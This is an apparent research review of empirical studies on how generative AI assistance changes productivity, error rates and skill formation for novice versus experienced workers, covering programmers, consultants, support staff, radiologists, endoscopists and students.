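People who had just joined GitHub used AI for 41 percent of their code, against 28 percent for the most experienced users. In the first version of their study, Daniotti and colleagues suggested that this would, other things equal, narrow the productivity gap between junior and senior programmers. The final version, from January 2026, covers about 160,000 developers and contradicts this. AI raised output by an estimated 3.6 percent overall, but early-career developers showed no significant benefit. The gains went to experienced developers, according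 to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

How much people use AI is therefore a poor guide to how much they gain from it. If experience is what makes AI useful, India's quick adoption will not by itself bring its junior programmers closer to senior ones elsewhere. But this evidence is weaker than a randomized trial. Daniotti and colleagues compared the same developer in periods of heavier and lighter AI use, and a developer who starts a big new project may write more code and use more AI for that reason. They also measured output in *commits*, or saved changes to code, which vary greatly in value.

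Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban later that month. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the ban to test the effect of losing access to ChatGPT. They compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it.

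The study counted people as less experienced if their GitHub accounts dated from 2017 or later. After Italy banned ChatGPT, the chance that a less experienced user there produced anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of about 23 percent. Project owners also accepted a larger share of this group's proposed changes. If the ban caused these gains, access to ChatGPT had presumably been holding the group back. Experienced users' overall output didn't clearly change, but they resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects.

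ChatGPT may have held them back by giving wrong answers. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it got 52 percent of 517 programming questions wrong, and people reading the answers missed the errors 39 percent of the time. But they acknowledge that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction. The effect on beginners peaked two days after the ban and then shrank, and some Italians soon got around the block. Copilot also remained available throughout, so the study measured the effect of losing one early chatbot, not AI help in general.

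### Experienced developers and the arrival of agents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested people who were already experts. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers usually used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to save time, but tasks took about 20 percent longer with it, according to METR (2026).

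This trial contradicts the idea that AI assistants speed everyone up, but it is not evidence that AI widens the gap between experts and beginners, because METR didn't test beginners. If experts slow down while beginners speed up, the gap narrows. The result also became outdated quickly. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant couldn't remember using agents at the start of the trial and thought that models had become far more capable within months.

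METR began another trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. This time, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks on which they expected it to help most. Both choices make AI look less useful than it is. A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

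In a progress report, METR (2026) concluded that more recent models do speed up developers materially, probably by more than the raw data suggest. METR also reported that many developers now run several AI agents at once on different tasks, so the time each task takes is no longer a good measure of how much work they get done in such trials.

METR's second trial is probably the closest so far to a randomized test of agents in ordinary work, but it did not compare weaker and stronger developers. The case that AI narrows skill gaps therefore still rests on studies of assistants, and METR's results give one reason to doubt that agents will have the same effect. The support assistant narrowed gaps partly because the best workers had nothing to gain from it, whereas experts do seem to gain from newer tools.

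### Why the results differ

Some tools contain expertise that weaker workers lack. The support assistant had learned from the company's best staff, who tended, for example, to ask more questions before deciding what was wrong. The best workers were therefore getting advice that came from people like themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among workers who had the assistant, the similarity between stronger and weaker workers' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning. For comparison, a single worker's own chats had a similarity of only 0.67 from one month to the next.

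Training on expert work can't be the whole explanation, though, because the general-purpose models ChatGPT and GPT-4.1 narrowed gaps in the writing experiment and in Argentina without any such training. In those tasks, as in customer support, the AI's suggestions were usually good enough to use. In the Argentine experiment, people who relied heavily on the assistant did well even if they put little effort into the task.

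The Kenyan business owners had a harder job because they had to decide which advice to follow. They asked similar questions and got similar advice, but the more successful owners chose better. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, use the term *judgement burden* for the expertise people need to tell usable AI output from unusable. They argue that AI widens gaps when users must do this screening themselves and narrows them when an expert has done it beforehand.

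Dang and Nguyen tested the argument in a first-year economics course at a British university. In 2024/25, a lecturer used NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from documents the user supplies, to produce podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides. A teaching assistant checked and corrected these materials before students in one half of the course received them. Marks were on average 2.34 out of 50 higher than past results would predict, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the weakest fifth of students. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because no group received the same materials unchecked, and extra study materials might help weaker students most regardless of who makes or checks them.

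In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 students at Texas A&M University spend three days studying how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use any resources except language models. Students who were good at writing prompts and checking the answers gained the most from ChatGPT, while those who were bad at it gained little or even did worse. Students who knew more at the start did not gain more, as they should have if subject knowledge is what people need to screen AI output, and neither did students with better grades.

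Using AI well may therefore be partly a separate skill that schooling and experience don't guarantee. It may also be fairly easy to support. Beginners' results became more even when Anand and Idan gave them a map of the topics to study and a suggested order. However, students rated their own skill with AI in the survey before the experiment, and such ratings can be unreliable.

Whether a company can offshore work to less experienced staff depends partly on who screens the AI assistant's suggestions. If experts have screened them in advance, the company can give the assistant to less experienced staff anywhere. If the staff have to judge each suggestion themselves, the company needs people with that skill wherever the work is done. Screening in advance also requires experts, but far fewer, and they don't have to be in the same country as the staff.

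The mix of skills within a group also matters. Benzell and Myers model a job as two tasks that both affect output. In the simplest version, a worker with skill *L*₁ at one task and *L*₂ at the other produces

*Y* = √(*L*₁ × *L*₂)

An AI tool can do the first task with skill *A*. Workers use it only if it is better than they are, so *A* replaces *L*₁ whenever *A* is larger.

In this invented example, a job consists of drafting and checking. In one office, an expert has a skill of 9 at both tasks, and a beginner has 4 at both. In another, a strong checker has 4 at drafting and 16 at checking, while a strong drafter has 9 at drafting and 4 at checking. Both offices get the same drafting tool, which improves over time.

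| Tool's drafting skill | Expert | Beginner | Gap | Strong checker | Strong drafter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 9 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

The tool at first narrows the gap in output between the expert and the beginner, because only the beginner drafts badly enough to need it. Once the tool drafts better than the expert, both use it. Because the expert is better at checking drafts, each further improvement in the tool's drafting raises her output more than the beginner's, and the gap eventually becomes wider than it was without the tool. In the other office, the gap widens from the start because the more productive worker is the one who needs help with drafting.

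The expert's advantage over the beginner widens again only when measured as a difference in units of output. She produces 2.25 times as much as the beginner without the tool and 1.5 times as much with it, and the ratio stays at 1.5 however good the tool becomes. The ratio would also rise if good drafting made up for poor checking less easily than this formula assumes.

Benzell and Myers list ten experiments. AI assistance narrowed the gaps between workers in seven of them and widened the gaps in three. They suggest that people who are good at one kind of mental work are usually good at others, and that the tools in most of these experiments were better than the weakest workers but not the best. Data on 1,618 Americans support the first point. Their scores on the math and verbal parts of the SAT, a college admissions test, had a correlation of 0.61, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1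 a perfect one. The correlation was not negative in any industry or occupation in the data.

Within a firm, however, people who hold the same job are often about equally productive overall, so somebody who is worse at one task is likely to be better at another. In Benzell and Myers's model of how workers sort themselves into firms, skills at different tasks are negatively correlated within each firm. A tool for a single task should then widen gaps between coworkers about as often as it narrows them. Yet some of the best evidence of levelling, including the customer-support study, comes from inside firms. Either sorting is much weaker in practice than in the model, or something else, such as access to experts' methods, explains those results.

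The model also can't explain the losses in Kenya. It assumes that people know how good the tool is and use it only when it would outperform them, so access to AI never makes anyone less productive. Benzell and Myers recognise that some experiments contradict this assumption. The struggling business owners seem to have followed advice they would have done better to ignore, which is the problem Dang and Nguyen describe.

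The two explanations lead to a similar expectation about agents. In the model, once AI does a task better than everyone, differences in output come only from the tasks that people still do. If an agent did all the drafting, the expert's and the beginner's output would differ only because of how well each checked the drafts.

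## Evidence on quality and errors

Many experiments on AI assistance count output, such as chats resolved per hour or pull requests per week. These counts can mislead. If a worker finishes sooner but makes more mistakes, her output rises while a colleague spends longer finding and fixing them. Any mistakes the colleague misses can harm the client.

### Faster work and the people who review it

GitHub records who wrote a piece of code and who reviewed it, so researchers can look for this transfer of work. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft after Copilot's preview release in June 2021. Copilot officially supported only some programming languages then, so the study compared contributors who worked in those languages with those who worked in others.

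The least active contributors made 43.5 percent more commits and submitted 17.7 percent more pull requests. Code needed 2.4 percent more rework before projects accepted it. Core developers, who know each project best, reviewed 6.5 percent more code and made 19 percent fewer commits.

Extra reviewing probably doesn't explain all of the 19 percent drop in core developers' coding. If each review took as long as before, a 6.5 percent increase in reviews could displace that much coding only if core developers were already spending about three-quarters of their time on reviews. Either reviews became much slower, or core developers had other reasons to write less code.

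In *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 people had made with AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They split the people into halves by how many commits they had made per year on GitHub. Pull requests from the less experienced half drew 4.52 times as many review comments, had a 31 percent lower acceptance rate and stayed open 5.16 times as long. In the most heavily discussed cases, the code often worked in isolation but didn't fit the project. One contributor had to adjust time limits repeatedly, probably because they couldn't reproduce the project's test environment locally.

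Beginners' code also drew more criticism before AI, and Asdaque and colleagues had no comparison group working without agents. Their results show that beginners' contributions are still harder to accept than experts', even with agents, but they don't show that agents caused the difference. The 5.16 figure also doesn't measure reviewers' time, because a pull request can sit open for days without anyone looking at it.

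Sometimes the extra work comes from outside the team. According to Xu and colleagues, the open-source project cURL stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws in January 2026, after a flood of AI-generated reports took up reviewers' attention without leading to anything they could fix.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customers asked for a supervisor less often once customer support workers had an AI assistant, so the assistant seems to have reduced the load on senior staff. The share of problems resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82 percent, which could be chance, and customer satisfaction stayed the same. The 15 percent gain in speed therefore did not lower quality on average.

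The average combines gains and losses. New and less skilled workers improved on both measures of quality, while the most skilled workers and those with more than a year in the job resolved a slightly smaller share of problems and got slightly lower satisfaction scores. These falls were statistically significant.

Even so, experienced workers came to follow the assistant more. At first, those with over a year in the job followed 30 percent of its suggestions, while those with less than three months followed 37 percent. After five months, the two groups followed it equally often. The most skilled workers also increased their use as quickly as everyone else, although they had little to gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that these workers began accepting adequate suggestions instead of writing better replies of their own. That could eventually weaken the assistant, which learns from the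 best workers' chats, but the researchers saw no sign of this during the study.

In an exam experiment by Choi and Schwarcz, law students showed a similar but stronger pattern. AI greatly helped those at the bottom of the class, while the better students did worse with it than without it.

### The consultant experiment

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested what happens when AI is good at one part of a job and bad at another. The participants were 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Most were early in their careers, and their effort in the experiment counted towards their bonuses.

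Every consultant first did a task without AI. Researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. The study used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023.

About half of the consultants, 385 people, planned a new shoe for a neglected market. The work had 18 parts, including brainstorming, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers chose this work because GPT-4 had done well on such tasks in advance tests. Consultants with AI completed 12.2 percent more parts and worked 25.1 percent faster. Graders who didn't know which consultants had used AI scored the AI users' answers about 32 percent higher on average. Graders with footwear design experience later rescored the answers and found a larger improvement.

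In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) reported that consultants who had scored below average on the first task improved on their own scores by 43 percent when they used AI, and those above average by 17 percent. Some of the difference would probably have appeared without AI, because people who do badly on one test partly through bad luck tend to do better on the next. Still, the stronger consultants clearly benefited, unlike the best support workers.

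The other 373 consultants had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers had adjusted the case until GPT-4 got it wrong when given the instructions and materials.

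| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Coherence and persuasiveness (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Across both AI groups, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. The abstract of the 2026 version gives this as 19 percent, but the proportional fall is about 23 percent. The share of wrong answers rose from about 15 percent to 35 percent. Training seems to have reduced accuracy further, although chance would produce a difference this large between the two AI groups about one time in twelve.

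AI also made wrong answers more convincing. Graders who had not seen the solution rated wrong recommendations roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher when they were written with AI. By that estimate, a wrong answer written with AI scored higher than the average correct answer written without it, so a partner who judged consultants by how well they argued would have trusted the wrong ones.

The 19-point fall comes from a single case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so it doesn't estimate how often AI misleads consultants. It does show that AI can lead well-paid professionals with a reason to do well to make a mistake that most of them would have avoided alone.

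Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the limit of AI's abilities a *jagged technological frontier* because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. They expect each new model to bring some more tasks within that limit. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would very probably solve the brand case. On OpenAI's professional tasks, trying the model first saved money with GPT-5 but not with GPT-4o.

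*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compared human experts with a leading model on a data-analysis task that required writing code. The experts still did better on average, and their results varied less. This consistency matters because a manager can plan around a tool that is always mediocre more easily than around one that is usually excellent but occasionally very wrong.

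### When a human check makes the answer worse

Before chatbots were common, researchers had run many experiments on people making decisions with advice from AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

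Whether combining people with AI helped depended on which performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, on which the AI was equally accurate.

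| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who knew birds well could apparently tell when to overrule the AI, while people who were bad at spotting fake reviews overruled it when it was right. If this holds for knowledge work generally, having a person approve AI output improves it only when that person is good at the task compared with the AI. Fewer people will meet that standard as models improve.

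These experiments are now dated, and most involved a different kind of work. About 85 percent of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, such as real or fake. In tasks that involved creating something, people working with AI outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.19 standard deviations, but this difference could be due to chance.

Early studies of chatbots in medicine found similar results. In one randomized trial with written cases, GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

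Doctors and AI can still be more accurate together if they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI alone, because their errors partly cancelled out. A firm could get some of this benefit by having the checker reach her own answer before seeing the AI's, but she would then save little or no time.

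### Automation bias, and whether experience protects against it

*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. People may adopt a wrong suggestion or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, lawyers in New York filed briefs that cited six fictitious cases.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. AI made them more accurate overall. But in about 7 percent of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer because of the AI. Earlier studies in other areas of medicine found rates of 6 to 11 percent. Time pressure didn't make such switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

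The experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI, which should help them when it is wrong. A mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues tested this. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

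| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the cases wrong. A hospital that tested them only on cases with correct suggestions might wrongly conclude that experience no longer mattered.

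Wrong suggestions were far more common here than they would be in a product a hospital would buy. The table also can't show how much of the fall in accuracy the suggestions caused, because it doesn't include the same radiologists' accuracy without suggestions. In a study of 223 health professionals that did include such a baseline, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that other research has found junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

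Outside medicine, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public in an experiment using identification tasks. The West Point participants were significantly less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI. They may have differed from the public in motivation as well as training, so this is weaker evidence about expertise.

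Motivation may explain some of experts' apparent protection against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used people recruited online, who had little reason to care about the answer. The other four all used experts on tasks that matched their work. But the consultants and the radiologists were also doing familiar work, and AI misled many of them.

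Other evidence suggests that experience doesn't always help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. The consultants with a year or less at the firm were about 12 percentage points less likely to solve the brand case. But this figure combines those who had AI with those who didn't, so it doesn't show that AI misled newer consultants more.

Experience seems to give partial protection against AI errors, probably most when an expert can check a suggestion quickly. In an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when each correction took extra effort. People who liked AI also corrected fewer. Asking the AI to explain its answers does not reliably help, since explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

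Checking may work better when the checker has something definite to compare the output with. In the British economics course that Dang and Nguyen studied, the teaching assistant could check each definition and quiz answer against the slides and readings the AI tool had used. The first drafts still needed corrections before release.

Better models make fewer errors, but people become more complacent as a tool seems more reliable. Suppose a new model makes 90 percent fewer errors and, as a result, checkers miss 80 percent of errors instead of 20 percent. Missed errors still fall, but only by 60 percent. A firm that expected a 90 percent fall would underestimate its missed errors by a factor of four.

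### When errors cancel the time saved

In the brand case, AI saved each consultant about 9 minutes on average, worth about $12 at $80 an hour. It also led to 19 more wrong recommendations for every hundred consultants. If nobody caught these errors, AI would have lost money once a wrong recommendation cost more than about $64, and bad advice about which brand to invest in would cost a real company far more.

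Usually somebody checks the work and catches some of the errors. Let *S* be the value of the time saved on each task, *C* the cost of an error that the checker misses, *R* the cost of repairing one that she catches, and *m* the share that she misses. The saving disappears when the number of extra errors per task reaches

*S* / (*mC* + (1 − *m*)*R*)

In this invented example, an AI assistant saves an expert 4 hours at $80 an hour (*S* = $320), and a repair takes 2 hours (*R* = $160). The table shows how many extra errors per hundred tasks it takes for the firm to stop gaining.

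| Share of errors the checker misses | Missed error costs $1,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98 | 28 | 8 |
| 55% | 51 | 11 | 3 |
| 80% | 38 | 8 | 2 |

The 55 and 80 percent rows roughly match the error rates of the very experienced and the inexperienced radiologists, respectively, when the suggestion was wrong. If each missed error costs $5,000, a firm can tolerate 28 extra errors per hundred tasks when its checkers miss 20 percent of errors, but only 8 when they miss 80 percent.

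For an offshore worker on $20 an hour, the same 4 hours would be worth only $80, and every number in the table would be a quarter as large. An AI assistant therefore pays for itself with low-paid staff only if they make fewer extra errors or the firm has better checkers.

The cost of a missed error is the hardest of these figures to estimate, because a few large errors can account for most of it. Perrett and colleagues therefore argue that tests of AI should measure the size of errors as well as average performance. If 99 missed errors cost $100 each and one costs $500,000, the average is about $5,100. A firm that tried an AI assistant on a few dozen tasks would probably see only $100 errors.

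## Evidence on learning and loss of skill

People can catch an error only if they have the skill to recognise it, and using AI may change that skill. Most experiments on output and errors tested people while they had access to AI, so the results can't show what the same people could do without it.

When people work with AI assistance, experienced workers may lose skills and beginners may never acquire them. People may also learn from the tool, as an apprentice learns by watching a good colleague.

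The effect of AI assistance on the expertise premium depends on what it does to workers' skills. If beginners never learn, experts become scarcer as they retire, and those who remain can charge more. If experts lose their skill, employers have less reason to pay them extra. If workers learn from the tool, the gap between beginners and experts stays narrower even when they work without it, and a support worker in Manila can take what she learned to another employer.

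To detect a lost skill, researchers need to measure experienced people without AI both before and after they start using it. To find out whether beginners learn, researchers need one group to practise with AI and a similar group to practise without it, and must then test both groups without it. If the tool teaches, the AI group will do better on that test. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes the change in a person's skill as

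Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

where *K*₀ is what she can do unaided before a period of AI use and *K*₁ is what she can do unaided afterwards. AI companies' usage records show only the work people produce with the tool, which can get better while *K* gets worse.

### Beginners who practise with AI

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. It consisted of four 90-minute math sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students solved practice problems and then took an exam without AI. During practice, one group had access to GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. A second group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only notes and textbooks.

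GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent, but its users scored 17 percent lower than the control group on the exam. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent and caused no detectable loss on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools were helping students learn.

Professionals learning something new can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python code library. All but four had at least four years of coding experience, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, and half of them were allowed to use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

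The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in a hundred. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill that people who check code need most. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, though four people without AI ran out of time and nobody with AI did.

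Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
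| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people who let the assistant write or fix the code averaged about 33 percent. The twelve who used it to understand the code averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people without AI. These groups are very small, and participants chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with. Participants also received a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to learn.

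In two pilot studies for this experiment, about 25 to 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Such cheating makes the groups more alike, so online experiments that don't record screens may underestimate both the harm and the benefit of AI.

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the task, but some effects last longer. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui, who gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic. Those who had used an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied conventionally.

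Fan also cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily answer. They did worse on supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones. Other things changed in those years too, but the obvious explanation is that students learned less and cheated more.

### Giving up sooner

People may also do worse after losing access to AI because they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 Americans in total. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, and some could use a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers to the fraction problems. Those participants then lost the assistant without warning, and everyone was given three more questions, which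 they could skip.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: no-AI group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but anyone with the assistant could solve enough problems by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. For the second experiment, they selected people with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap fell to 6 points, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

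In that second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. But people who had the assistant and reported not using it solved 89 percent. Having an assistant they didn't use could hardly have made them better at fractions, so these groups probably differed from the start in ways that the three-question pretest missed.

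Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort than before. Adults can't have forgotten how to subtract fractions after ten minutes with a chatbot. Participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, and an employee with a deadline would presumably try harder. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because the test began as soon as participants lost the assistant.

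### Doctors with decades of practice

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the system turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

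The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent in the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

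There is good reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with fuller schedules may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which would be expected if those high rates were partly due to luck.

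The doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations with AI switched on, below the original 28.4 percent, though the difference could be chance. In randomised trials, similar systems raised detection by about 8 points. Busier clinics or healthier patients would explain the low detection both with and without AI. Skill loss could explain both only if it outweighed the AI's help.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

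| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate afterwards differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but that remaining gain disappears after adjustment for differences between patients, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as big as the Polish one. The AI also never helped these doctors find more growths, so they may have relied on it too little to lose much skill.

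The timing also differed, as the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may appear while people use the tool and fade after they stop. That would be reassuring about the doctors' underlying skill but less so about their work, because few employers that adopt AI will withdraw it. A typical checker will be more like the Polish doctors, who usually had AI help but sometimes worked without it.

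A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, lasted three years. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline in that time, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. However, doctors can improve for many other reasons over three years, and those improvements could hide a loss of skill.

There is even less evidence on trainees. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combines the results of randomised trials, found that none of them tested the doctors without AI afterwards.

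### When people learn from the tool

The AI assistant in the customer-support study sometimes broke down, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to see what workers could do without it. During outages, workers were still more productive than they had been before they received the assistant. The gain was larger for those who had used it longer, and especially for those who had followed its suggestions closely.

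This is some of the best evidence that people can learn from AI in an ordinary job. Most of the workers were in the Philippines, so much of the skill gained stayed with people there and didn't depend on the software. However, the study covers only one company, and workers who follow advice closely may also be quicker learners in general.

In the Argentine experiment, Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away after the business task and asked participants to explain the root cause of the problem and recall some details. People who had used AI did no worse than people who hadn't. Among the less educated, AI users did 0.171 standard deviations better, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Among the better educated, AI users also did slightly better, but that difference could be chance.

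In the follow-up, the less-educated AI users still scored 0.200 standard deviations below the better-educated ones. The gain of 0.171 is also small compared with the 1.242 that AI had added to the same group's scores on the main task. The follow-up used the same business problem as the main task, so AI users may have remembered a good answer that the assistant helped them find. Cruces and colleagues don't present it as a general test of skill, which would need a new problem.

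An experiment by Contractor and Reyes came closer to testing this. According to Fan, access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised, unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations among 211 people, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain went mainly to people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to write text lost their advantage when they no longer had access to it.

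AI can also help by judging people's own attempts. Fan describes an experiment with 968 people in which participants practised responding with empathy while an AI system evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, far more than in any study where the AI did the work.

Chess players have trained against computers for decades. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites research by Gaessler and Piezunka, who found that this training raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Weaker players gained most, and players at world-champion level gained nothing. The computer was the opponent, so players still had to find every move themselves, and they could not use computers in tournaments.

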